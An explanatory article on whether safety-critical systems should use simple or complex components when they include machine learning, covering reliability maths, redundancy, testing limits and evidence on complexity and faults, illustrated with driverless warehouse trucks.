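# Simple or complex components in safety-critical AI systems

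## What it means for a component to be simple, complex and reliable

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause other serious harm. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, radiation therapy machines and car brakes. Over several decades, engineers have made some of these systems very dependable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on how such systems might include artificial intelligence, cites commercial jets, whose fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

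Safety-critical systems are starting to use machine learning, in which a program fits its behaviour to data instead of following a programmer's rules. Machine learning is attractive mainly for what engineers call an open world, a setting that nobody has fully mapped or modelled in advance. A self-driving car, for example, will meet obstacles and road conditions that its makers never listed. Nobody knows how to write down what a pedestrian looks like in every coat, posture and light, but a deep neural network can learn to recognise most pedestrians. Such a network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which are set during training.

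The designer must therefore choose between a complex component, which may perform better, and a simple one, which may be easier to get right and to show to be right. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on the work of the computer scientist Lui Sha, illustrates the choice with power steering. The powered mechanism improves performance by making the car easier to steer, while a plain mechanical linkage provides safety by keeping the car under control if the power fails. Sha has also expressed the trade-off as a formula in which reliability falls with complexity and rises with effort. He starts from the premise that complexity leads to bugs, but this holds only when everything else is equal, which is often not the case in AI. A very simple person detector, for example, may have no bugs and still overlook people.

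### The warehouse truck

In a hypothetical warehouse, twenty driverless trucks encounter a total of 1,000 people a day who are in their way, and a truck needs to stop for each one. The trucks are required to fail for at most 1 person in 100,000. Each truck detects people with a camera and a neural network, and the network misses about 1 person in 1,000.

At that rate the fleet misses one person a day, while the requirement allows one every hundred days. Some of the people missed may jump aside and avoid injury, but the designer can hardly rely on that. If nothing else on the truck detects people, the network misses them a hundred times too often.

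### Components, failures and how to count them

A component here is a part of a system with its own task and its own share of the reliability requirement, such as the truck's person detector or its brakes. Where to stop dividing a system into components is partly a matter of convenience. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats every component as a system made of further components, until the inner structure is invisible or of no interest. A neural network has many layers, but a designer who sets a target for the detector can treat the network as one component.

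The same paper distinguishes between "failure", "error" and "fault", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, internal or visible from outside, that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Suppose the training images contained few crouching people. That is a fault, which lies dormant until a worker crouches to pick up a box. The network then reports an empty aisle, which is an error inside the truck, and the truck drives on, which is a failure.

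Reliability is the probability that a component does what it must for a stated time or number of demands. For components that run continuously, engineers usually work with a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour, mile or year. If the failure rate λ stays constant, the reliability over a time t is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

If a component fails at a constant rate and has a mean time to failure of ten years, its failure rate is 0.1 a year. Its chance of surviving the first year is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. Its chance of surviving ten years is about 37 percent, and fifteen years about 22 percent. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, defends the assumption of a constant rate on the grounds that most equipment spends most of its life on the flat part of the "bathtub curve", after early defects have shown up and before wear sets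 in. Software does not wear out, and its failure rate depends on how often it receives an input that triggers a latent fault.

A component that acts only on certain occasions is more naturally measured by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when the system needs it. For the truck's network, this probability is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying it by the number of demands per day gives the daily failure rate, so at 1,000 demands a day the network fails once a day on average. If the warehouse doubles its staff and the trucks meet twice as many people, the failure rate doubles even though the network is unchanged.

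Mixing up the two measures can mislead. The National Academies committee points out that an error rate of 5 percent is excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program names the object in a photograph, whereas validation methods for safety-critical software support failure rates below 10⁻⁹. It considers the gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. The gap is real, but the two numbers can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of pictures and a failure rate must be stated per hour or per mile. Naming objects is also a different task from noticing that somebody is in the way. A designer does better to compare the network's misses per person with the misses per person that the requirement allows, as with the truck.

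### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Reliability is about whether a component does its task, while safety is about whether anyone comes to harm. Engineers call a system safe when its risk, a combination of how often harm occurs and how bad it is, is below a level that society tolerates. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, argues in a Communications of the ACM column that reliability and safety are different properties and sometimes conflict. Her simplest example is a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but safe to fire only in the desert. A chemical plant can make its product without interruption while poisoning the surrounding land. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe on that launcher, but engineers reused it on the Ariane 5, which exploded.

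The truck can go wrong in the same way. If the written requirement mentions only people who stand or walk, a detector can satisfy it on every demand and still let the truck run over someone who has fallen. Conversely, a truck with a flimsy camera that breaks every week is unreliable, but it hurts nobody if losing the picture always applies the brakes.

The truck with the bad camera can avoid harm because it has a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is absent. A stopped vehicle is in a safe state, at least on a warehouse floor, and so is a reactor after shutdown. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, describe how much this simplifies the design of Canadian nuclear plants. Once a shutdown starts, it must run to completion, so the software needs almost no logic for reversing one. An aircraft in flight has no safe state,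 so its designers have to keep it working.

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* states the general rule that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety*, written by a reliability engineer with more than thirty years in the field, quotes this rule and agrees that a reliable operation can be unsafe, but maintains that reliability and safety are correlated, if not directly. The two sources disagree less about a component whose only job is protection, because Leveson makes an exception for systems whose sole goal is safety. A detector that exists to stop the truck for people comes close to being such a system, so its reliability matters a great deal to safety, provided that its requirement is right.

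### What "simple" can mean

An engineer who calls a component simple may mean that it solves an easy problem, that its implementation is small, or that it has few interactions with other parts. Components that are simple in one of these senses but not another are more common than one might expect.

Wassyng and colleagues distinguish problem complexity, the inherent complexity of the simplest version of the task that is still complete and accurate, from programming complexity, the complexity of the implementation. They conjecture a "conservation of complexity", in which good technique can remove needless complication from a program but cannot make the program less complex than the problem. They concede that nobody knows how to measure either kind of complexity well, and lines of code serve as a rough proxy.

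Code length is a poor measure of a neural network's simplicity, because a short program can run a network with a billion parameters, and those parameters determine almost all of its behaviour. A simple implementation in AI must therefore have few parameters, or few rules, as well as little code. One definition that Wassyng and colleagues adopt applies better to AI: a complex component is one that is "difficult to understand and verify".

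Dividing a program into modules does not necessarily make it simpler, because the complexity can move into the interactions between them. In one business application that Wassyng and colleagues describe, more than 80,000 functions in a middle layer could call three functions in the database below. They also repeat a story, for which they have no written confirmation, about an X-ray therapy machine whose control software shared data with the billing system. Somebody left the machine's shields open by mistake and the patient received an overdose. At the next visit, the software fetched the patient's record from the billing system and restored the same settings.

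Since technique cannot shrink the problem, the remaining option is to give the critical component a smaller problem. The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario illustrates this. Its control system has to keep a constantly changing chain reaction at the highest power that the safety limits permit, and it runs to more than 500,000 lines of code. Its shutdown systems, which are physically separate from the control system, take 30,000 to 40,000 lines. They mostly compare measurements such as pressure and temperature with fixed limits and shut the reactor down when a measurement exceeds its limit. Wassyng and colleagues argue that this reduces the work of verification by much more than the difference in code size, because the number of cases to examine grows exponentially with size. The limits themselves come from complex scientific computation, but engineers can do that work in advance, without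 time pressure.

Detecting whether a person is ahead of the truck is hard. It is much easier to detect whether anything solid is within two metres, but the truck will then also stop for pallets.

### Parts that must all work, and parts of which one is enough

A designer who knows how reliable the components are still has to work out how reliable the system is. If every component must work for the system to work, the components are in series. If they also fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of their reliabilities, according to NIST.

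R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

If a system needs two parts and each works 99 percent of the time, both work with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the system fails on about 2 percent of demands, nearly twice as often as either part alone. Stopping a truck requires a camera, a network, a computer and brakes to all work, so their combined failures must stay within the allowance of 1 in 100,000. Each additional part that has to work uses up some of that allowance, which is one argument for simplicity.

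When any one part is enough, the parts are in parallel. The system then fails only if all of them fail together, and the US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter with formulas for both arrangements, multiplies the failure probabilities instead:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

The same two parts, each failing on 1 percent of demands, now fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of them, or 1 in 10,000. Engineers use the term redundancy for having more than one means of doing the same task. On paper, it lets two mediocre parts form a very reliable pair.

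The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one part makes the failure of the other no more likely, and often they are not. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a common-cause failure in its 2022 glossary as the failure of two or more components "due to a single specific event or cause", such as a design deficiency, a maintenance error, a natural phenomenon or a change in ambient conditions. Even a few such failures can make the multiplied figure far too low. Over 10,000 demands, each of the two parts fails about 100 times, and if the failures are independent, both fail together about once. If a shared cause accounts for just ten of each part's hundred failures, both fail together at least ten times.

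Two cameras on one truck look down the same dark, dusty aisle, and two networks trained on the same photographs may both be weak at detecting crouching people. Putting the parts in separate boxes does not solve this, and Wassyng and colleagues note that separation alone cannot prevent a design error that both parts share. The usual remedy is diversity, a form of redundancy in which the parts are built differently so that they may fail on different occasions. Whether they do must be tested by experiment, and researchers have run such experiments on separately written programs.

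Leveson goes further and rejects combining component probabilities into an estimate of safety at all. She writes in Communications of the ACM that most such assessments count only random hardware failures and assume independence, and that virtually every accident she has examined involved a system whose assessment had ruled it out. Her evidence is incomplete, because someone who studies accidents does not see the systems whose assessments turned out to be right. But it is a good reason to treat the parallel formula as showing what redundancy could achieve if the parts shared no weakness, and to ask for separate evidence that they share none.

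## Setting the reliability target and checking whether testing can show it

### From a tolerable accident rate to a target for each part

A reliability target starts from how much harm an operator, a regulator or the public will tolerate. For the trucks, tolerating one failure to stop every hundred days gives the target of 1 person in 100,000. If the warehouse doubled its staff and the limit stayed at one failure every hundred days, the target would tighten to 1 in 200,000.

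The target covers everything a truck needs to stop. When the probabilities are small, the chance that at least one part fails is very close to the sum of the parts' separate chances, so the designer can divide the allowed failures among the parts. If the camera, the computer and the brakes each get 1 of the 10 failures allowed per million demands, 7 remain for the network, or about 1 in 143,000 demands. The designer can change this split, and it makes sense to give the largest share to the part that is hardest to improve.

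A wrong estimate of one part's failure rate can lead engineers to work on the wrong part. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives an example in which a program and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part has no backup. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. Engineers commonly enter an implausibly low rate for software, such as 10⁻³¹, and the third part then seems to be the only weak point. If the evidence supports no better than 10⁻² for the program, the program and the mechanical part fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, assuming their failures are independent. That is ten times the third part's rate, so the engineering effort should go to the pair instead.

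IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that use electronics and software, sorts reliability targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level covers a tenfold range. SIL 3, for example, runs from 1 failure in 10,000 demands to 1 in 1,000.

| Level | Failures per demand, less than | Failures per hour, less than |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
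| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |

The truck's SIL depends on which column of the table is used. Its 1 in 100,000 is at the strict end of SIL 4 in the per-demand column. In the hourly column, one failure in a hundred days among twenty trucks running round the clock is one in 48,000 truck-hours, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The per-demand column suits functions that a plant rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown, while the hourly column suits a truck that meets people all day. The truck's SIL is therefore a poor measure of how hard the network's task is.

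Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that the standard, oddly, sets a numerical target for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software in it meets its share of that target. The standard recommends development methods instead. They think such a demonstration should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which assessors have received an adequate one.

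### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the tester chooses n so large that a component exactly at the limit would pass every test only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

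The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

To show that the trucks miss no more than 1 person in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss, which takes three days. To show that they miss no more than 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 encounters, which takes 300 days. Showing that the network alone stays within its allotted 7 misses per million encounters would take about 430 days. If the team changes the network on day 200, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier encounters tested only the old network.

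A confidence of 95 percent means that a component worse than the limit would have failed the test at least 95 percent of the time. It does not mean that the component has a 95 percent probability of meeting its target. A component that meets the target can also easily fail the test. A network that misses exactly 1 person in 100,000 has only a 5 percent chance of passing 300,000 encounters without a miss. To have a 90 percent chance, it would have to miss only about 1 in 2.8 million.

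The method is practical for a modest target. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility company that volunteered to show that its reactor's software-based protection system would fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The company owned a simulator for generating realistic sets of sensor readings that require a shutdown. 4,603 correct responses in a row would support the claim at 99 percent confidence. The target could be this modest because the reactor had other lines of defence, notably a simple secondary system without software.

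If the software fails during such a test, engineers have to repair it and then decide how long the next test should be. Repeating the original test is not always enough, because software that never improves will pass if it is tested enough times. A network that misses 1 person in 100,000 has a better than even chance of passing at least one of fourteen 300-day tests. Littlewood and Wright propose a Bayesian rule, which starts from a stated belief about the failure probability and revises it as results come in. A failure on the first demand lengthens the next test to 6,634 demands, a failure on the 1,000th lengthens it to 5,635, and a failure on the last shortens it to 2,033.

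Their rule does not allow for the possibility that the repair introduces a new fault. This omission is serious for a neural network because retraining can change its response to every picture. Unless the team has evidence that the new network is at least as good as the old one, starting again from zero is safer.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

Aviation and other life-critical uses have much stricter targets than the warehouse. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testing to such a target would take. It assumes a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure. Ten copies running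 side by side would take 114,155 years, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. The paper notes that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the target, through a test with no failures, would take three times as long.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement as testers find and remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. For software that handles ten inputs a second, the mission target corresponds to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the fitted trend reaches that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure so rarely that finding that one bug would take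 about 340,000 years. For the experiment's other five programs, the estimates were between 45,000 and 680,000 years. All these figures assume that the trend continues perfectly at failure probabilities for which nobody has data.

The exception is a system that receives inputs slowly and that testers can run quickly. The expected test time is approximately

D = R × K × t / P

where R is the time one test takes, K the number of inputs per hour in real use, t the length of the mission in hours and P the permitted failure probability. With a tenth of a second per test, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years. One input an hour brings the time down to 31.7 years, one a day to 1.32 years and one a month to 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that designers cannot choose K, since a flight control system needs its ten inputs a second, and that slow systems usually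 take longer over each input. The tester also has to check every answer, which may take longer than producing it.

This exception partly applies to the truck's network. Each truck encounters about 50 people a day, and if a computer can run the network on a recorded encounter in a tenth of a second, 300,000 recordings take little more than eight hours. The fleet still needs 300 days to collect them, and somebody has to establish where the people were. The team can then test each new network overnight, but once developers have studied the misses and retrained the network to avoid them, passing the same recordings no longer shows how it handles people who aren't in the recordings.

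### Miles driven by self-driving cars

The best-documented attempt to show reliability through use involves self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the failure-free formula to US roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

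Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. If their true fatality rate is 20 percent lower, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference needs about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the corresponding test for injuries needs 161 million miles.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, it reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. For crashes with a serious injury or death, that means about 3 instead of the 58 expected of human drivers. A gap that wide is unlikely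 to be due to chance, and it takes far fewer miles to show than the 20 percent improvement in the RAND calculation.

Waymo's mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million, but it does not satisfy RAND's test, which requires zero deaths and assumes that the vehicle never changes. Waymo combines the miles driven under all its software releases, and it gives no separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for statistical significance. The company made the comparison itself, though it used federally required crash reports and methods it had published in peer-reviewed journals. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the cities in the comparison get little snow. Quartz (2026), reporting on an earlier edition of the figures, noted analysts' concern that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

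The larger difficulty for a designer is that these statistics became available only after the cars had carried passengers for hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument with its evidence, to decide whether new software is safe enough, and afterwards uses the crash record to check that process.

### What a test has to assume

The number 3/p is valid only if the tests resemble real use, the component stays the same, and the tester notices every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood say the distribution of inputs must be identical, not just similar, to that in real use. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. Records of normal operation contain no such combination. If it occurs in a new application, the software stops doing its critical task, even if it has a long record of success.

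A neural network is sensitive to much more ordinary changes. Suppose the truck's network misses 1 standing person in 2,000 but 1 crouching person in 50. If 2.5 percent of the people the truck encounters are crouching, the network misses about 1 person in 1,000 overall. If the warehouse then installs low shelves and the share of people crouching rises to 10 percent, the network misses about 1 in 400, even though the network itself has not changed.

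A tester who knows the new proportions can correct the results for them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes dividing test cases into classes, modelling how often each class occurs in use, and weighting the results accordingly. This handles crouching if testers made it a class and tested it often enough. It cannot account for conditions that nobody listed, which are common in the open-world settings that make machine learning attractive.

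The tests must also be independent. 300,000 encounters with the same forty workers, wearing the same jackets every day, provide much less information than 300,000 encounters with strangers. One weakness in the network can also cause a run of misses. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows mathematically that consecutive failures require more subsequent testing than the same number of scattered failures.

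A failure is easy to recognise when a program has an exact specification. A test oracle is a means of deciding whether an output is right, and for a reactor shutdown it can compare the readings with the limits. No such rule can decide whether a picture contains a person, so people have to label the pictures, and they make mistakes. If labellers miss a person or mark one who isn't there in 1 of every 1,000 pictures, 300,000 pictures will have about 300 wrong labels, while a network exactly on target will make about 3 errors. Reviewers would have to recheck every picture where the network and the label disagree, and they would still overlook any person whom both the network and the labeller had missed.

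### Simulation and prior confidence

Simulation produces encounters much faster than testing in a warehouse or on a road, and it lets testers concentrate on dangerous situations. It also makes the oracle easy to build, because the simulator already contains every person's position. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that, outside road driving, developers may be able to test a complete system sufficiently if they can automate the tests or have high confidence in a realistic simulation. The reactor company was in that position because its simulator only had to reproduce sensor readings. A simulator for the truck has to reproduce the look of people, clothing, dust and light. If it doesn't draw a certain kind of reflection, even a billion simulated encounters can't show how the truck would respond to one.

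Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, observe that a tester who has covered every difficult scenario on a list still doesn't know how often the car will crash in use, because the list doesn't record how often each scenario occurs. The number of bugs found doesn't show this either, because some bugs cause failures far more often than others. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of those may improve safety less than removing one fault that appears every five years. Their models show that neither testing chosen scenarios nor driving ordinary miles is always better.

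Another way to shorten testing is to count what engineers knew beforehand. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete statement of belief about every possible failure rate, which few engineers could defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a conservative version that needs much less. The engineers state only a goal, ε, and their confidence, θ, that the system already meets it. The method then works with whichever full set of beliefs fits that statement and gives the least favourable answer. When testing produces no failures, this worst case is a system that either just meets the goal or is barely worse than the limit p that the engineers want to show. For 95 percent confidence the required distance comes to

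n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

With θ at 90 percent, the odds in favour of the system are 9 to 1 before testing. Confidence of 95 percent requires odds of 19 to 1, so the tests only have to slightly more than double them. If a car's makers aim for it to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, supporting the claim that it is at least as safe as them then requires 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. With θ at 10 percent, it requires 476 million. The comparison with RAND's figure is loose because Bayesian confidence is the probability that the claim is true, while RAND's confidence is not. If the truck's designer aimed for 1 miss in 10 million, the same formula would give about 75 days of testing with strong prior confidence and about 520 days with weak prior confidence.

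The reduction in testing depends entirely on that prior confidence, and it disappears quickly once failures occur. If there are 43 deaths during testing, showing that the system is 20 percent better than human drivers takes 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by the classical method. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the engineers' original goal.

Updates also require more testing. After 69 million miles with one version, engineers who are 99 percent sure that the next version is no worse need another 19 million miles to make the same claim for it. If they are only 80 percent sure, they need 170 million, more than twice what the first version took. This odd result arises because they are no longer relying on a strong belief about the first version, but on a much weaker one about how the two compare.

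Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from relatively simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These don't have to use machine learning, so engineers can verify them with conventional methods.

### How much complexity the tests can support

A designer can also use the formula to work out the strongest claim that the available testing could support. If the warehouse team retrains its network every 30 days and tests each version only in use, it gets 30,000 encounters per version. Even if a version misses nothing in those encounters, the team can only claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the target. The team could get more encounters by retraining less often or building a large store of fresh recordings, but neither would provide nearly enough for a target like 10⁻⁹.

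If a component has few enough possible inputs, testers can try all of them. Ashmore reports a test setup that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. On a modest 32-core machine, it could try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals within a day. Testers would then no longer have to estimate how often the program gives a wrong output, although the sensors feeding it could still fail and its requirements could still be wrong. A rule that stops the truck when a distance reading falls below two metres can be tested this way, but a component that takes a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels can't, because the picture has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values.

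When tests can't show that a component meets its reliability target, the remaining confidence has to come from some other property of the design. Engineers may be able to prove something about the component, or they can add a simple second way to reach the safe state, so that the complex part doesn't have to meet the whole target alone. Proofs about neural networks are possible only within limits. The reactor's owners had added a second way to reach the safe state, so a target of 1 in 1,000 was enough for their software. A designer who uses a complex network without a proof or a second way to reach the safe state can claim only the reliability that the tests support, even if the network is much more reliable.

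## Deciding whether a simpler component would fail less often

When testing can't show that a complex component meets its target, a designer may consider replacing it with a simpler one. Whether the simpler component would fail less often depends on what causes the failures. A smaller program usually has fewer bugs, but a component can also fail because its task is hard, and simplifying the component does not make the task easier.

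### Sha's model of complexity and effort

Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, questioned the widely held belief that diversity makes software robust. The University of Illinois slides add two assumptions to his premise that complexity leads to bugs. Developers fix the obvious bugs quickly, but the last few are much harder to find. Every project also has a limited budget, so effort spent on one part is not available for another. The slides express the effects of complexity and effort in a formula for reliability over a time t:

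R = e^(−kCt/E)

The failure rate is kC/E, where C is the complexity of the software, E is the effort that goes into it, and k is a constant. Halving the complexity or doubling the effort therefore halves the failure rate. Each further halving through effort takes more additional effort than the one before. If one unit of effort gives a failure rate of 0.1 a year, reaching 0.05 takes two units and reaching 0.025 takes four.

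This formula is itself an assumption. The slides' only justification for it is that it fits the assumptions about complexity and bugs, but many other formulas would fit them too.

### Three voted versions or one simple backup

The slides apply the formula to a component with a mean time to failure of ten years, which has a reliability of 0.905 after one year. A designer could instead have three versions of it and use majority voting, which takes the output on which at least two versions agree. Copying one program three times would not protect against bugs, because every copy would have the same ones, so developers have to write the versions separately. If the versions fail independently, all three work with probability R³ and exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R). The voted system's reliability is the sum:

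R(voted) = 3R² − 2R³

If each version gets the full budget, this comes to 0.975 after one year. After 15 years it is only 0.127, while a single component still has 0.223. To find where the advantage changes sides, set the two reliabilities equal:

3R² − 2R³ = R

Dividing by R and rearranging gives (2R − 1)(R − 1) = 0. The two reliabilities are therefore equal at the start, where R = 1, and again at R = 0.5, which a component with this failure rate reaches after 6.9 years. After that, each version is more likely than not to have failed, and the voted system is less reliable than the single component because it needs two working versions instead of one. Voting also reduces the mean time to failure from 10 years to 8.3.

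Building three versions at full budget costs three times as much as building one. If the three share a single budget, each gets a third of the effort and its failure rate triples to 0.3 a year. The voted system's reliability after one year is then 0.833, lower than the single component's.

Sha's alternative is to add a simple backup that meets only the critical requirements. Suppose the backup has a tenth of the main component's complexity and the two split one budget equally. The main component's failure rate doubles to 0.2 a year, and the backup's is 0.02. The main component then has an 18.1 percent chance of failing within a year, and the backup has a 2.0 percent chance. If their failures are independent and the system always switches to the backup when it should, the chance that both fail is 0.36 percent, so the reliability is 0.996.

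| Design | Reliability after 1 year | Reliability after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.905 | 0.223 |
| Three voted versions, full budget each | 0.975 | 0.127 |
| Three voted versions sharing one budget | 0.833 | below 0.001 |
| Component and simple backup sharing one budget | 0.996 | 0.754 |

Only part of the backup's advantage comes from its simplicity. Two versions of full complexity sharing the same budget would have a reliability of 0.967 after a year if the system always knew which one was working. Making one of them ten times simpler would reduce the failures from 33 in 1,000 to fewer than 4.

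The result against voting on a shared budget is much less secure because it depends on the length of the mission. By the same formula, three versions that share a budget are more reliable than one component for about the first five months, and a safety-critical component should spend its whole mission within that period. If a single version would fail with a probability of 1 in 1,000, three versions built with a third of the effort would each fail about 3 times in 1,000, but at least two would fail in the same mission only about 27 times per million.

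The result also depends on the formula. If the failure rate fell with the square root of effort, which fits the assumptions equally well, the three versions would reach 0.932 after a year and beat the single component. The simple backup would still be better, at 0.998. For very reliable components, the case against voting must therefore depend on evidence that separately written versions fail together, and the budget argument adds little.

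### A simple component that does the wrong task

In Sha's formula, failures result from bugs that developers could remove with enough effort, but many failures in AI have a different cause. Suppose everyone in a warehouse is supposed to wear an orange vest, and the designer replaces the truck's neural network with a rule that stops the truck when enough of the picture is orange. The rule takes a few dozen lines of code and may have no bugs. But if 1 person in 50 forgets the vest, the rule misses twenty times as many people as the network did.

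The slides include an example in which simplifying works. A student has to write a program that sorts a list. He can use bubble sort, which is slow but easy to write, or quicksort, which is fast but which he has only a 50 percent chance of getting right. A correct, fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one earns a B, and an incorrect one fails. Bubble sort is the safe choice because it sorts every list correctly and gives up only speed, whereas the vest rule gives up part of the critical task.

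The same question applies to smaller simplifications. Wassyng and colleagues list several ways to simplify the problem a program has to solve, including fewer inputs, looser timing requirements and no error handling. Some of these can be dangerous in a safety function. Giving the truck's detector another half second to respond may make the detector easier to program, but a truck moving at two metres per second would travel an extra metre before braking.

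A designer should check that the simpler component can do the whole critical task before asking whether it would have fewer bugs.

### Whether complexity predicts faults

Researchers have tested the link between complexity and bugs by measuring the parts of real programs and counting the bugs in each. Most traditional measures of complexity add little to predictions based on the number of lines of code, although the results vary between systems.

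El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, studied 174 classes from a telecommunications framework. A class is a unit of a program that combines data with the operations on it. Failures in use had revealed 192 faults in 70 of the classes. Four measures of complexity were associated with faults before the researchers accounted for size. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in a weighted count of a class's operations multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.74. When the researchers held the number of lines of code constant, this factor fell to 0.80, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and the other three associations disappeared too. Size remained a significant predictor of faults.

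Not everyone agrees that researchers should hold size constant. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounding variable has to come causally before the variable it confounds, but nobody can measure a class's size earlier than many of its other properties. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) points out that adding dependencies between parts usually takes more lines of code, so it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the dependencies increased and the lines did not. These are good objections to the statistics, but they don't make the complexity measures more useful to a designer, because if a measure rises and falls with size, it is easier to count lines.

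Later evidence is less clear. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) examined seven measures in 23 systems. Class size consistently explained part of the association with faults for only one measure, the number of other classes to which a class is coupled. For most of the others, whether it did varied from system to system.

Size is also an unreliable guide. In *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) studied two releases of a telephone switching system, with 140 and 246 modules. In one release, 10 percent of the modules contained all the faults that appeared after release, but made up only 12 percent of the code. Cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program, was not significantly better than size at identifying the faulty modules, according to Queen Mary University of London's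 *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, which summarises the study.

Fenton and Ohlsson also found that 93 percent of the faults discovered before one release, and 77 percent before the other, were in modules that had no faults afterwards. A high fault count before release may simply mean that testers examined a module thoroughly. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated the analysis on five releases of another telephone system, but found that the same modules tended to be faulty before and after release. It counted only faults from tests at customers' sites as post-release faults, while Fenton and Ohlsson also had data from the first year of operation. In these five releases, which had 71 to 302 modules and 1,523 to 5,369 faults each, the correlation between a module's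 size and its number of faults ranged from 0.06 to 0.37, where 1 would be perfect.

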